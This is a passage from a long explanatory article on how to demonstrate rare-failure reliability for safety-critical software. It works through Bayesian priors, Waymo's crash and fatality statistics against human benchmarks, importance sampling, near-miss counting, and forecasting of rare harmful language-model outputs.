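clean miles. (The 19 is the odds that correspond to 95% confidence.) With θ at 90%, this is 69 million miles, and with θ at 10%, it is 476 million. The ordinary zero-failure bound, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used in a well-known study, requires 275 million.

### Whether priors are arbitrary

The gap between 69 million and 476 million miles is a good reason to be suspicious of priors. A manufacturer could avoid about 400 million miles of testing by declaring itself 90% confident instead of 10%. The zero-failure bound doesn't depend on a prior, so a company and its critics will calculate the same bound from the same miles.

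The zero-failure bound doesn't account for other evidence people have about a system's safety. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a car whose machine-learning system has a simple, separate backup that can bring the car to a safe stop. Engineers can verify the backup by conventional methods and check how often similar verified systems turned out to be safe. After the same number of clean miles, the bound would be the same for this car and one with no backup.

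People who use the bound to make decisions may also be relying on a prior without realising it. If θ is 50%, Zhao and colleagues' formula requires 273 million miles, almost exactly the RAND figure. In this example, reading the 95% upper bound as a 95% chance that the car is safe enough requires about as many miles as starting with even odds that it is 100 times safer than a human driver, though the right starting odds are higher for some cars and much lower for others.

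Regulators have relied on prior evidence. Bishop and colleagues describe how regulators licensed Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, in the early 1990s. The software in its main protection system was originally supposed to fail on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence, which included the quality of the development process and detailed analysis of the code, was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that a limit of 1 in 1,000 was acceptable, partly because the backup system was better than the original safety case had claimed. The regulators accepted the software under the new limit. Extensive realistic testing supported that limit only after they had licensed the reactor. Bishop and colleagues complain that nobody stated how confident the assessors were in either number.

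The objection seems right about priors that nobody can defend, but it doesn't justify ignoring good evidence. Conservative Bayesian inference makes the dispute more manageable because the assessor must defend only one or two numbers, not a whole prior distribution. A regulator can also repeat the calculation for every value of θ that a reasonable critic might propose. If the car passes only when θ is above 80%, the argument should be about whether the evidence supports a value that high.

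Conventional priors can also hide assumptions. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, revisited the reactor test in which a uniform prior requires 4,602 clean demands for an 82% chance of completing the next 1,000 without failure. They kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior consistent with those three probabilities requires 51,882 clean demands. The difference comes entirely from the uniform prior's smooth shape within each range, and an assessor might have evidence for the three probabilities but none for the shape.

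### The chance that a system has no faults

The worst-case answers improve a lot if the assessor can give some probability that the system has no faults and so will never fail. Strigini and Povyakalo studied an assessor who will state only this probability. The worst prior consistent with that statement again puts all its probability on two failure rates, zero and a rate high enough to be dangerous but low enough that the system could plausibly have survived the test.

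Suppose a fleet of cars has used a safety system for a year without a failure. If the assessor originally gave the system a 50% chance of being fault-free, the chance of another year without a failure for a fleet of the same size is at least 83%. If they gave it 90%, the chance is at least 97%. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior knowledge gives 50%. The difference is larger over longer periods: for the next ten years, the chance of no failures is at least about 60% if the assessor started at 50%, while the formula gives 9%.

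As the period being predicted gets longer, the guarantee falls towards the assessor's prior probability. This is one reason to release a system in stages, as *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) suggests for aircraft, so that each period of safe operation supports a prediction about the next.

For a system that many people will use, a good chance of being fault-free may be worth more than any failure rate that testing could show. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compare three cases. A reactor's protection system might face 60 demands in 30 years, so a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gives it a 94% chance of never failing. A fleet of 400 airliners would make 3.6 million flights over the same period, so even a rate of one failure in 10 million flights gives only a 70% chance of no failures. For a million cars making 3 billion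 trips, one failure per billion trips gives a 5% chance. A 90% probability that the software has no dangerous faults gives at least a 90% chance of no dangerous failures in all three cases.

Bertolino and Strigini think such a probability is plausible for a very simple program that engineers have checked thoroughly, such as one that compares a sensor reading with a threshold. It can also be plausible for a particular kind of failure that a formal proof has excluded. Even then, testing is worthwhile, because a 99% chance of having no faults doesn't limit how bad the system could be in the other 1% of cases. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission, and one realistic test would have revealed a problem.

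A large neural network is a poor candidate for this argument. If Wiesbrock is right that such models will always get some inputs wrong, the probability that one is fault-free is zero. The argument could still apply to a simple safety system built around the model, like the backup in Zhao and colleagues' car.

### After a failure or a change

A strong prior that reduces the testing needed while the record is clean may increase it after a failure. In one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, a car has had one fatal event and the company wants to show that the rate of such events is below about 4 per billion miles. A uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles in total. The assessor with 90% confidence in the engineering goal needs 3.88 billion, because the worst prior now puts that 90% on a car so safe that a fatal event would be almost impossible. The event is then strong evidence against the car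 being good.

Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, found that less detailed failure data can lead an assessor to a more optimistic conclusion. They studied a monitor that decides whether a self-driving car should intervene, which can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. Suppose the assessor has set a minimum for the total failure rate but none for each type of failure. If the log records only that one failure occurred, enough clean trials can restore the assessor's confidence. If the log also records the type of failure, no number of clean trials can restore it, because the worst prior may give that type almost zero probability in a good monitor. Salako and Muhammad propose calculating confidence for every combination of failure types that could have occurred and using the lowest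 result.

The worst case also depends on the question and on the statistical model. A prior that gives a conservative estimate of the chance of failure on the next demand may not give one for the next 1,000. If the assessor also doubts that the trials are independent, a longer clean record can lower the guaranteed confidence. In Salako and Muhammad's calculations, that confidence rises at first and then falls towards zero, because a very long run of successes might mean that the car has only driven in easy conditions. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extended the method to dependent trials.

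Zhao and colleagues offer an alternative to restarting the count of successes from zero each time developers update a model. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million clean miles, enough for an assessor who was 90% confident that it met its engineering goal. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no less safe, it needs no further miles. If they are 99% sure, it needs about 19 million, and if 80% sure, about 170 million.

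Oddly, the last figure is higher than the 69 million miles that the old version needed on its own. Zhao and colleagues explain that the assessor is 90% confident that the old version met the goal but has no such confidence in the new one, only an 80% belief that it is no worse than the old one. A team with independent evidence for the new version could do better by using that evidence directly.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) applies the same approach to a self-driving car that moves to new conditions. In its example, 200 clean test scenarios in the new conditions give a worst-case confidence of 84% that the car meets its target. Adding 1,000 clean scenarios from the old conditions raises this to only about 90%, and adding more of them has very little effect.

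### Whether software needs to be ultra-reliable

If testing can't show that a system fails less than once in a billion hours, and nobody has good grounds for a strong prior, it may be better to make failures less harmful. Bishop (2013) argues in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?* that a fixed failure rate is the wrong measure for software, because engineers can remove a fault from the whole fleet once it has caused a failure.

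In his model, if engineers have a 10% chance of finding and fixing a fault after each failure, the fault causes ten failures on average before they remove it. If pilots and backup systems prevent an accident in all but 1 failure in 1,000, one dangerous fault causes an average of 0.01 accidents over the life of the fleet. This average doesn't depend on the failure rate, as long as the airline grounds the fleet during each repair. If the aircraft keep flying and each repair takes three months, the average rises to 0.021 accidents.

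Bishop applies this to a type of avionics unit that testing has shown to fail less than once in 10,000 hours. With the backups but no repairs, the accident rate is at most 100 per billion hours. With repairs, he calculates an average of 1.3 per billion hours over five years, but he seems to have counted the fleet's hours twice, and his own assumptions give about 2.7. Both figures are close to the target of one per billion hours, although the method requires only fairly modest evidence about the software itself.

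The risk is higher than average at the start, when the fault is still there. Bishop also acknowledges that regulators don't currently accept arguments of this type. His model needs a prior too. He assumes that the software has only one dangerous fault; two faults would double the expected number of accidents if the airline grounded the fleet during each repair. He also assumes that repairs introduce no new faults, although he admits that they occasionally do.

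## Self-driving cars: how a record grew from too small to informative

Between 2009 and 2015, Google's self-driving cars drove about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. The United States had about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles, so average human driving over the same distance would have had only about a 1.4% chance of causing a death. The lack of deaths was therefore almost no evidence that the cars were safe. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated that 275 million miles without a death would be enough. Google's project is now a company called Waymo, and by June 2026 its cars had driven nearly that far with nobody at the wheel.

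### How many miles it takes to compare a car with a person

Kalra and Paddock first asked how far the cars would have to drive without a death to show that their death rate was no higher than the human one. Rearranging the zero-failure bound gives the number of miles: n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p), where c is the confidence level and p is the human death rate per mile. At 95% confidence, this is 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years.

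Even a very safe fleet will eventually have a fatal crash, so Kalra and Paddock next asked how far the cars would have to drive to estimate their death rate to within a fraction δ of its true value. A count of x deaths varies by chance by about √x, which makes the 95% margin of error about 1.96/√x of the count. Setting that equal to δ gives the number of deaths needed, and dividing by the assumed death rate λ gives the miles:

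n = (1.96/δ)² / λ.

If the cars' death rate equals the human rate, a margin of 20% requires 96 deaths over 8.8 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

Their third question was how far the cars would have to drive to show that they were better than human drivers. If H is the human death rate and λ is the cars' lower one, the formula is

n = λ × ((1.645 + z) / (H − λ))².

The 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly declaring the cars better to 5%. The value of z sets the chance of detecting a real improvement, which is 50% when z is 0 and 80% when z is 0.842. If the cars' death rate is 20% lower than the human rate, they must drive 5 billion miles for a 50% chance of detecting the difference and 11 billion for an 80% chance. If their rate is only 5% lower, an 80% chance takes 215 billion miles.

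Injuries and crashes are much more common than deaths, so the same formulas give much shorter distances.

| Question | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, rate at most the human one | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A 20% improvement, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

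The size of the improvement matters as much as how common the event is. For cars with an 80% lower death rate, an exact calculation gives a required distance of about 580 million miles, with up to two deaths allowed. That is about a twentieth of the distance needed to show a 20% improvement. Kalra and Paddock's third formula gives about 177 million miles for the same cars, which can't be right because even a record with no deaths requires 275 million. The formula relies on a bell curve, and they recommend it only when the expected number of events is above 30.

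Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" before releasing their cars to the public. Waymo's record is consistent with this, because the company built it mostly by running a taxi service, so the strongest statistical evidence for releasing the cars came after their release.

### The record by June 2026

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They drove about 50 million of these between April and June, more than twice what Kalra and Paddock's imagined fleet would cover in a year. Over the whole distance, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had, which works out to about 3 crashes instead of 58. If the estimated human crash rate is exactly right, the 95% confidence interval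 for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

The record took several years to become this informative. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) describes an early comparison that covered only 7.1 million miles. At the overall human rate that Waymo now uses, people would have had about 1.5 serious crashes over that distance, so even a record with no serious crashes would have been weak evidence. By December 2025, Waymo had about 3 serious crashes against 38 expected, a reduction of 92%. Six months later, the expected number had risen by 20, but the count was still 3. The count may yet rise, because Waymo classifies a crash as serious only if a police report does, and lists it as "unknown" until it obtains the report. The most recent months are therefore probably the least complete.

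More common events give firmer estimates. Waymo's cars had about 183 crashes with a reported injury, against about 1,024 expected, a reduction of 82%. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. It is 96% for crashes between vehicles at intersections, but only 48% for rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of the 183. Waymo counts crashes regardless of who was at fault.

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is an independent comparison made for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that American insurers fund. It found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers, counting crashes of the kind people would report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as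 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for humans. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes. The 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 60% to 76%. Waymo's cars were 91% less likely than human drivers to run into the vehicle in front, and 40% less likely to be hit from behind.

According to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026), Waymo said the IIHS result validated its own analysis of its first 56.7 million miles. The result supports the company's methods but adds few new trials, because both analyses cover largely the same driving. The IIHS researchers also had to rely on Waymo for the mileage and on crash reports that companies file themselves.

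### Making the crash counts comparable

Comparing raw counts of reported crashes would make robotaxis look much worse than they are, because robotaxi companies report crashes that human drivers don't. Until 2025, federal rules required the companies to report even very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that people generally have to report only crashes that injure someone or cause more than about $1,000 of damage. They often don't report those either, and about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes never reach the police.

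Waymo handles this by concentrating on injuries and airbag deployments, which companies must always report. It also raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the estimated 32% that people don't report. Without that correction, its 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments, so its advantage there may be somewhat larger than it reports.

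The IIHS researchers removed minor crashes from the robotaxi data instead. They read descriptions of 736 crashes involving several companies' vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them. They counted a crash if an airbag went off, but usually not if someone complained of pain but left the scene.

These judgements could be wrong, but probably not by enough to remove the difference. Jang used a language model to apply a similar standard, and it classified about 27% of a comparable set as reportable. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, from 64 to 79, its reduction would fall from 68% to 61%. To match the human rate, Waymo would need more than three times as many reportable crashes as the researchers found. The comparison may also understate Waymo's reduction, because it counts Waymo crashes that should be reported but only human crashes that were reported.

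The choice of human benchmark has a larger effect. Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but only 1.95 in Phoenix. Its cars had 0.67 in San Francisco, a 90% reduction from the local benchmark. Against the Phoenix benchmark, the reduction would be only 66%. Waymo also adjusts for where its cars drive within each city, since crash rates are generally higher in denser areas. It can't adjust for the time of day, because the human mileage data come as annual averages.

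The two analyses also differ widely in San Francisco, where IIHS found a reduction of only 35%. Some of the gap must come from counting different crashes over different years, and some may come from Waymo's adjustment for denser areas. IIHS's overall human crash rate also doesn't seem to be weighted by how much Waymo drove in each city. Collision Repair Mag reports that the rate is based on 900,509 human crashes, and dividing these by the 222 billion miles people drove gives the overall rate of 4.06 per million miles. A city where people drive a lot therefore counts for more in that average, even if Waymo drove little there.

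Both analyses exclude freeways from the human driving data. This partly answers an objection that Henry Liu, an engineer at the University of Michigan, raised in Zipper (2026), *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*. Liu said it was unfair to compare Waymo's mostly slow urban driving with ordinary human driving, which includes fast roads. But the exclusion means that neither result applies to freeways, where Waymo still has few miles. The results also don't apply to snow, which is rare in all five areas. Miller (2026), in *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*, reports that Waymo's cars drove past closed ramps into construction sites several times before a recall in June 2026.

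Empty cars also complicate the injury figures, because they have nobody inside to injure. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's cars drive nearly half their California miles without a passenger. In the crashes that Jang compared, someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless-car crashes and 66% of the human-driven ones. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with someone inside, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap.

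But they probably don't account for most of Waymo's advantage. The company says its airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes in which any vehicle's airbags went off were also down 82%. Crashes that injured pedestrians, who are outside the car anyway, were down 93%.

### Cities with no serious crashes

Waymo's cars had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, and the company lists all three as a 100% reduction, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these cities than for others. Multiplying the miles driven in each city by the human rate of serious crashes gives m, the number of serious crashes expected from human drivers over the same distance. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have a chance of about e^(−m) of having none.

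| City | Miles (millions) | Human rate per million miles | Expected crashes | Chance of none at the human rate | 95% ceiling on Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.22 | 1.9 | 15% | 0.35 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.17 | 3.6 | 3% | 0.14 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.15 | 10 | about 1 in 20,000 | 0.045 |

In Atlanta, the ceiling is above the human rate, so the local record alone can't rule out that Waymo's cars are more dangerous than human drivers there. The ceiling is slightly below the human rate in Austin and about 70% below it in Los Angeles. Because Waymo rounds its rates to two decimal places, the chance for Los Angeles could be anywhere from about 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 33,000. The rounding makes little difference in the other two cities.

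Atlanta's record is quickly becoming more informative. By the end of March, Waymo had driven only 5.4 million miles there without a serious crash (Waymo, 2026), and a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would have had about a 30% chance of doing the same. That chance falls to 5% at about 13.6 million miles, so a record still free of serious crashes by then would be stronger evidence that Waymo is safer than human drivers. Results from other cities also give Atlanta's residents some reassurance, though how much depends on how similar the driving is.

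Waymo's count of serious crashes in Los Angeles may no longer be zero. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes a crash on July 26, 2026, in which a car seriously injured a pedestrian, crossed into the opposite lane and hit a Waymo. Waymo classifies a crash by the worst injury to anyone in the whole sequence of collisions, so this one may enter its data as serious even though the pedestrian was hurt before the Waymo was hit. But a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had only about a 1 in 2,100 chance of at most one serious crash over the Los Angeles miles to June. In Atlanta, a single serious crash would raise the corresponding chance from 15% to 43%.

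Small samples can also mislead, as they did in Austin. IIHS found that Waymo's crash rate there was 4% higher than the human rate, but according to Collision Repair Mag the researchers had data from only about 555,000 miles. At the overall human rate, people would have about 2.3 reportable crashes in that distance, so Waymo probably had two or three. If it had two, the 95% interval for its crash rate runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times the human rate.

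Waymo later reported 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark over 21 million miles in Austin, or about 11 crashes against 68 expected. The 95% interval for that reduction is about 71% to 92%. This figure doesn't directly correct the earlier one, because IIHS counted all crashes that people would report and Waymo counted only those with injuries. The earlier sample was also too small to show whether Waymo's cars were worse than human drivers in Austin, so the two results aren't evidence that the cars started out worse and then became much better.

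### Many versions of the software

Waymo changed its software throughout this period, so no single version drove all 271 million miles. The company combines data from different versions because separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and it points out that most of the miles are recent. Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" for incident data after major updates.

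An update can also fail without affecting the crash rate. In Atlanta and Austin, Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights. Waymo said it had fully deployed a software fix by November 17, 2025. A year later, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, the federal road safety regulator began examining whether the fix had worked, and stated that most of the reported incidents had happened after that date. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so crash data alone would not have revealed the failures.

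### Deaths

According to NBC Bay Area, the first fatal crash involving a driverless car was a pile-up in San Francisco in January 2025. Boing Boing (2025) reported a second fatal crash involving a Waymo, in Tempe, near Phoenix, that September. The third was in Dallas in August 2026, when a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). The Waymo was empty, according to EVwire. The law firm Reyes Law counts the same three crashes through August and found nothing in the records to establish that a Waymo had caused a death.

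Counting only the crashes that Waymo caused would make its record look better but would make the comparison with human drivers unfair, because human death rates include deaths in crashes that somebody else caused.

Matthew Raifman, a safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, calculated Waymo's death rate when its cars had driven about 127 million miles and had two fatal crashes. The rate was one death every 64 million miles, worse than the American average of about one every 80 million. The same calculation for June 2026 gives one death every 136 million miles, because the cars had driven much further with no more fatal crashes in the five areas. Waymo went from looking worse than human drivers to looking much better in a few months, but neither result means much with only two deaths.

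At the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human driving would lead to about three deaths in 271 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would have two or fewer deaths over that distance about 43% of the time. The 95% interval for Waymo's death rate runs from about a twelfth of the human rate to nearly two and a half times it.

Raifman's calculation is also biased against a small fleet. It counts a death in a collision between a Waymo and a human driver entirely against Waymo's miles, whereas the national rate spreads a death in a collision between two human drivers over the miles both vehicles drove. The national rate also includes freeways and places where Waymo doesn't operate, which makes it an imperfect benchmark.

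Waymo agrees that it has too few miles to compare deaths separately, and counts them with serious injuries. The large reduction in serious crashes is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but deaths could fall by a different amount. Liu suggests that robotaxi crashes might be deadlier than similar crashes with human drivers if robotaxi passengers are less likely to wear seat belts.

Koopman, in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, estimated that at the rate its cars were then driving, Waymo would need about 20 years without a death to show that it was as safe as the average human driver. The fleet has grown so much since then that it has already driven nearly 275 million miles, but not without deaths. With two deaths, Waymo would need about 580 million miles to bring the 95% ceiling on its death rate below the human rate, and with three, about 710 million. Zipper reports that Koopman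 thinks a clear comparison would take around 2 billion miles. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo would need more than eight years to get there.

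## Learning about rare failures without waiting for them

Showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, by the rule of three. On one machine, that is about 340,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) argues that the usual ways around this problem don't work. In its example, a system has a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average.

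Engineers usually fix bugs as they find them, so the failure rate falls during testing. A reliability-growth model fits a curve to this fall and uses it to predict the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli fitted one to a program whose chance of failing on an input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. On the fitted curve, each further repair cuts the failure rate by a factor of about four, so engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. But they can't remove a bug until it causes a failure, and the 23rd would cause one only about once in 100 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take about 340,000 years.

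Another idea is to have three teams write the program separately and let the three versions vote, so that the system fails only when at least two versions fail together. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two will fail together about three times in a trillion. If the versions always fail on the same runs, voting achieves nothing. Butler and Finelli point out that testing can't settle which is closer to the truth. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures, and engineers who therefore assumed independence would calculate a failure rate about 300 times too low. (In experiments, separately written versions have failed together more often than independence predicts.)

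Butler and Finelli found one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs. The number of inputs matters more than the number of hours, so a system that receives one input a month in service, but can process a test input in a tenth of a second, would need only about 16 days of testing. This doesn't help with a flight computer, which receives about ten inputs a second.

Their argument assumes that testers draw inputs at the same frequencies as in actual use and record only whether each trial failed. Testers who know more about the system, or measure more in each trial, sometimes need far fewer trials.

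### Testing where failures are likely

If a program fails mostly on one rare kind of input, testers can include more inputs of that kind and then correct for having done so. Statisticians call this importance sampling. The tester has to know how often each input x comes up in use, P(x), and chooses how often it will come up in the test, Q(x). A failure on x then counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures, and the estimated failure rate is

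(1/n) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the trials that failed.

Suppose that 1 scan in 1,000 shows a faint tumour, and that the hospital's program fails on 10% of these scans and never on any others. Its failure rate is 1 in 10,000, so a test on 1,000 ordinary scans would probably show no failures. If half of the 1,000 test scans show faint tumours instead, the hospital will see about 50 failures. Faint tumours are 500 times more common in this test than in use, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The 50 failures then count as 0.1 in 1,000 scans, which matches the true rate of 1 in 10,000. The standard error is about 14% of the estimate. The hospital would need more than 500,000 ordinary scans to get the same precision.

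This hospital knew where to look for failures, but testers often have to search for them. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) turned school maths problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, giving about 100,000 versions of each problem. Their procedure fills the blanks at random, notes which values appear in the versions a language model gets wrong, and uses those values more often in the next round. For one model, 82% of the failures on a problem about juggling came from versions containing the fraction 2/7. The procedure reduced the testing needed by up to 156-fold, but in most settings the reduction was less than fivefold, and it almost vanished where errors were common and scattered. These figures are for the majority answer over several attempts, and Kim and colleagues expect smaller reductions for single answers.

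Kim and colleagues could also calculate the true failure rates, and they reported only those estimates whose 99% intervals contained the true rate about 99% of the time. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't filter the results like this.

Importance sampling is harder for long drives in traffic. The correction multiplies together one ratio for each altered manoeuvre, so after hundreds of such manoeuvres a few crashes can dominate the estimate. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* reports that many methods can therefore handle only short scenes with few road users.

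Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* by altering the simulated traffic as little as possible. They built a simulated highway from records of real driving in Michigan. Every second, the simulator estimated how likely each nearby car was to make each manoeuvre, and how likely that manoeuvre was to cause a crash with the vehicle under test. It multiplied the two probabilities and added up the results for each car. It then made dangerous manoeuvres more likely for the car with the highest total, while the others drove normally. This changed fewer than 2% of the manoeuvres around the test vehicle.

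Feng and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles, one of which crashed about every 513,000 miles and the other about every 1.54 million. To estimate the first vehicle's crash rate to within 30%, accelerated simulation needed 87,400 short drives, while ordinary simulation needed 43.9 million, about 500 times as many. For the second vehicle, accelerated simulation needed 23,200 and ordinary simulation 141 million, about 6,000 times as many. The two methods gave matching crash rates.

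The simulator needs a stand-in for the vehicle under test to estimate which manoeuvres are dangerous, because the testers may not know how the vehicle itself works. The stand-in used the same kind of driving rules as the first vehicle, which might have made that vehicle too easy a test of the method. But the method reduced the testing needed even more for the second vehicle, which had learned to drive by trial and error.

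### Proving most of the input space safe

The hospital's estimate relied on the program rarely failing on ordinary scans. For some software, engineers can prove a claim like this. They divide the possible inputs into regions, prove that the software can't fail in some of them, and test only inputs from the rest. If the remaining regions account for a share w of use, and n trials there show no failures, the 95% ceiling on the total failure rate is about 3w/n. When w is 1%, a ceiling of 1 in 100,000 requires 3,000 clean trials instead of 300,000.

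*How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) presents a tool that chooses between proof and sampling as it runs. In one example, a safety monitor receives mostly small numbers and can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of use. The tool proves in one step that all smaller inputs are safe, so the failure rate can't exceed 0.57% even before any sampling. Each trial on the remaining inputs is then worth about 175 ordinary ones. On programs with rare failures confined to particular regions, the tool needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling.

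The ceiling is accurate only if the figure for w is. If the unproven region makes up 5% of use rather than the assumed 1%, the ceiling is five times too low. It is fairly easy to measure w because nobody has to check the program's outputs. If 1,000 of 100,000 logged inputs fall in the unproven region, and the inputs are independent, the 95% upper bound on w is about 1.05%.

Ray and Thakkar's tool calculates w as if the inputs varied independently. Independence seems doubtful for the aircraft warning system they use as motivation, which could fail at certain combinations of altitude, descent rate and distance from the ground.

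Proof also requires a precise definition of failure, and nobody can write a formula for what a tumour looks like. Proof, like the argument that software has no faults, therefore suits the simple safety systems around a neural network better than the network itself.

### Counting near misses

Testers can also count precursors, which are milder and more common than the failure they care about. The rate of serious failures is the rate of precursors multiplied by the share that turn into serious failures. For vehicles, one common precursor is a short post-encroachment time, the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it.

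Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source self-driving program, in 150 simulated runs where a pedestrian crossed in front of the car at a crosswalk. Autoware never hit the pedestrian. If the runs were independent, its collision rate for this mix of cases would be below 2% with 95% confidence, but they were 50 cases repeated three times, so the limit could be nearer 6%. In six runs, Autoware entered the pedestrian's path less than a second after the pedestrian had left it, a weakness that a count of collisions would have missed.

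To convert those six near misses into a collision rate, testers would need to know how many near misses of this kind occur for each collision. That ratio can differ a lot from one driver to another. Waymo's human benchmark, for example, implies 58 serious crashes for every 1,024 crashes with an injury. Applying the benchmark's ratio to Waymo's 183 injury crashes predicts about 10 serious ones, but the company had reported only 3 by June 2026. The prediction would have been too pessimistic, even if Waymo later reclassifies a few crashes as serious. A similar prediction could be too optimistic for a car that brakes well but occasionally fails to see a pedestrian at all, because that car might have very few near misses for each person it hits.

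In a simulator, testers can measure the share directly with a method called multilevel splitting. They run the simulation until a near miss occurs, save that moment, restart from it many times and count how many restarts get closer to a crash. If a failure has three stages and each has a 1 in 100 chance of following from the one before, its overall chance is 1 in a million, but a few thousand runs per stage are enough for a rough estimate. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar approach for outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Splitting works badly if some failures happen without passing through the milder stages.

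### Extrapolating from the worst scores

A language model's answers vary from run to run, so a question that has never produced a harmful answer may still have a small chance of producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measured this chance for a sample of questions and used the highest values to forecast the risk from a much larger set of questions.

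Jones and colleagues first estimate, for each question, the chance p that the model's answer shows the unwanted behaviour. They then convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, allows three shapes for the tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the one in which the logarithm of the share of questions above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit that line to the ten scores and extend it to the score that only 1 question in n would exceed. They convert that score back to a probability, which is their forecast of the highest p among n questions.

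For example, suppose the top 1% of questions each have at least a 1 in a million (10^−6) chance of producing a harmful answer, and the top 0.1% have at least a 1 in 10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and a straight-line extrapolation assumes it keeps shrinking by a third with every further factor of ten. The worst of 100,000 questions should then have a chance of about 1 in 60. If the measurement for the top 0.1% had been 1 in 20,000, the forecast would have been about 1 in 160.

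Jones and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to extract information about dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the highest chance among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings they tried, which included forecasts for up to 900 times as many questions as in the sample, 72% were that close. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

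Across all settings, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have missed by an average factor of at least 3,000. But most of the chances being forecast were tiny, and in absolute terms the average error was less than two percentage points.

The method needs fewer questions, but it can still need many trials. In most of their tests, Jones and colleagues could read the probability of one particular answer directly from the model. But to measure the chance of any useful answer, they had to sample at least 100 answers to each question. Importance sampling can reduce the number of samples needed. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), 1,000 weighted samples per question mostly gave the same estimates as 10,000 ordinary ones.

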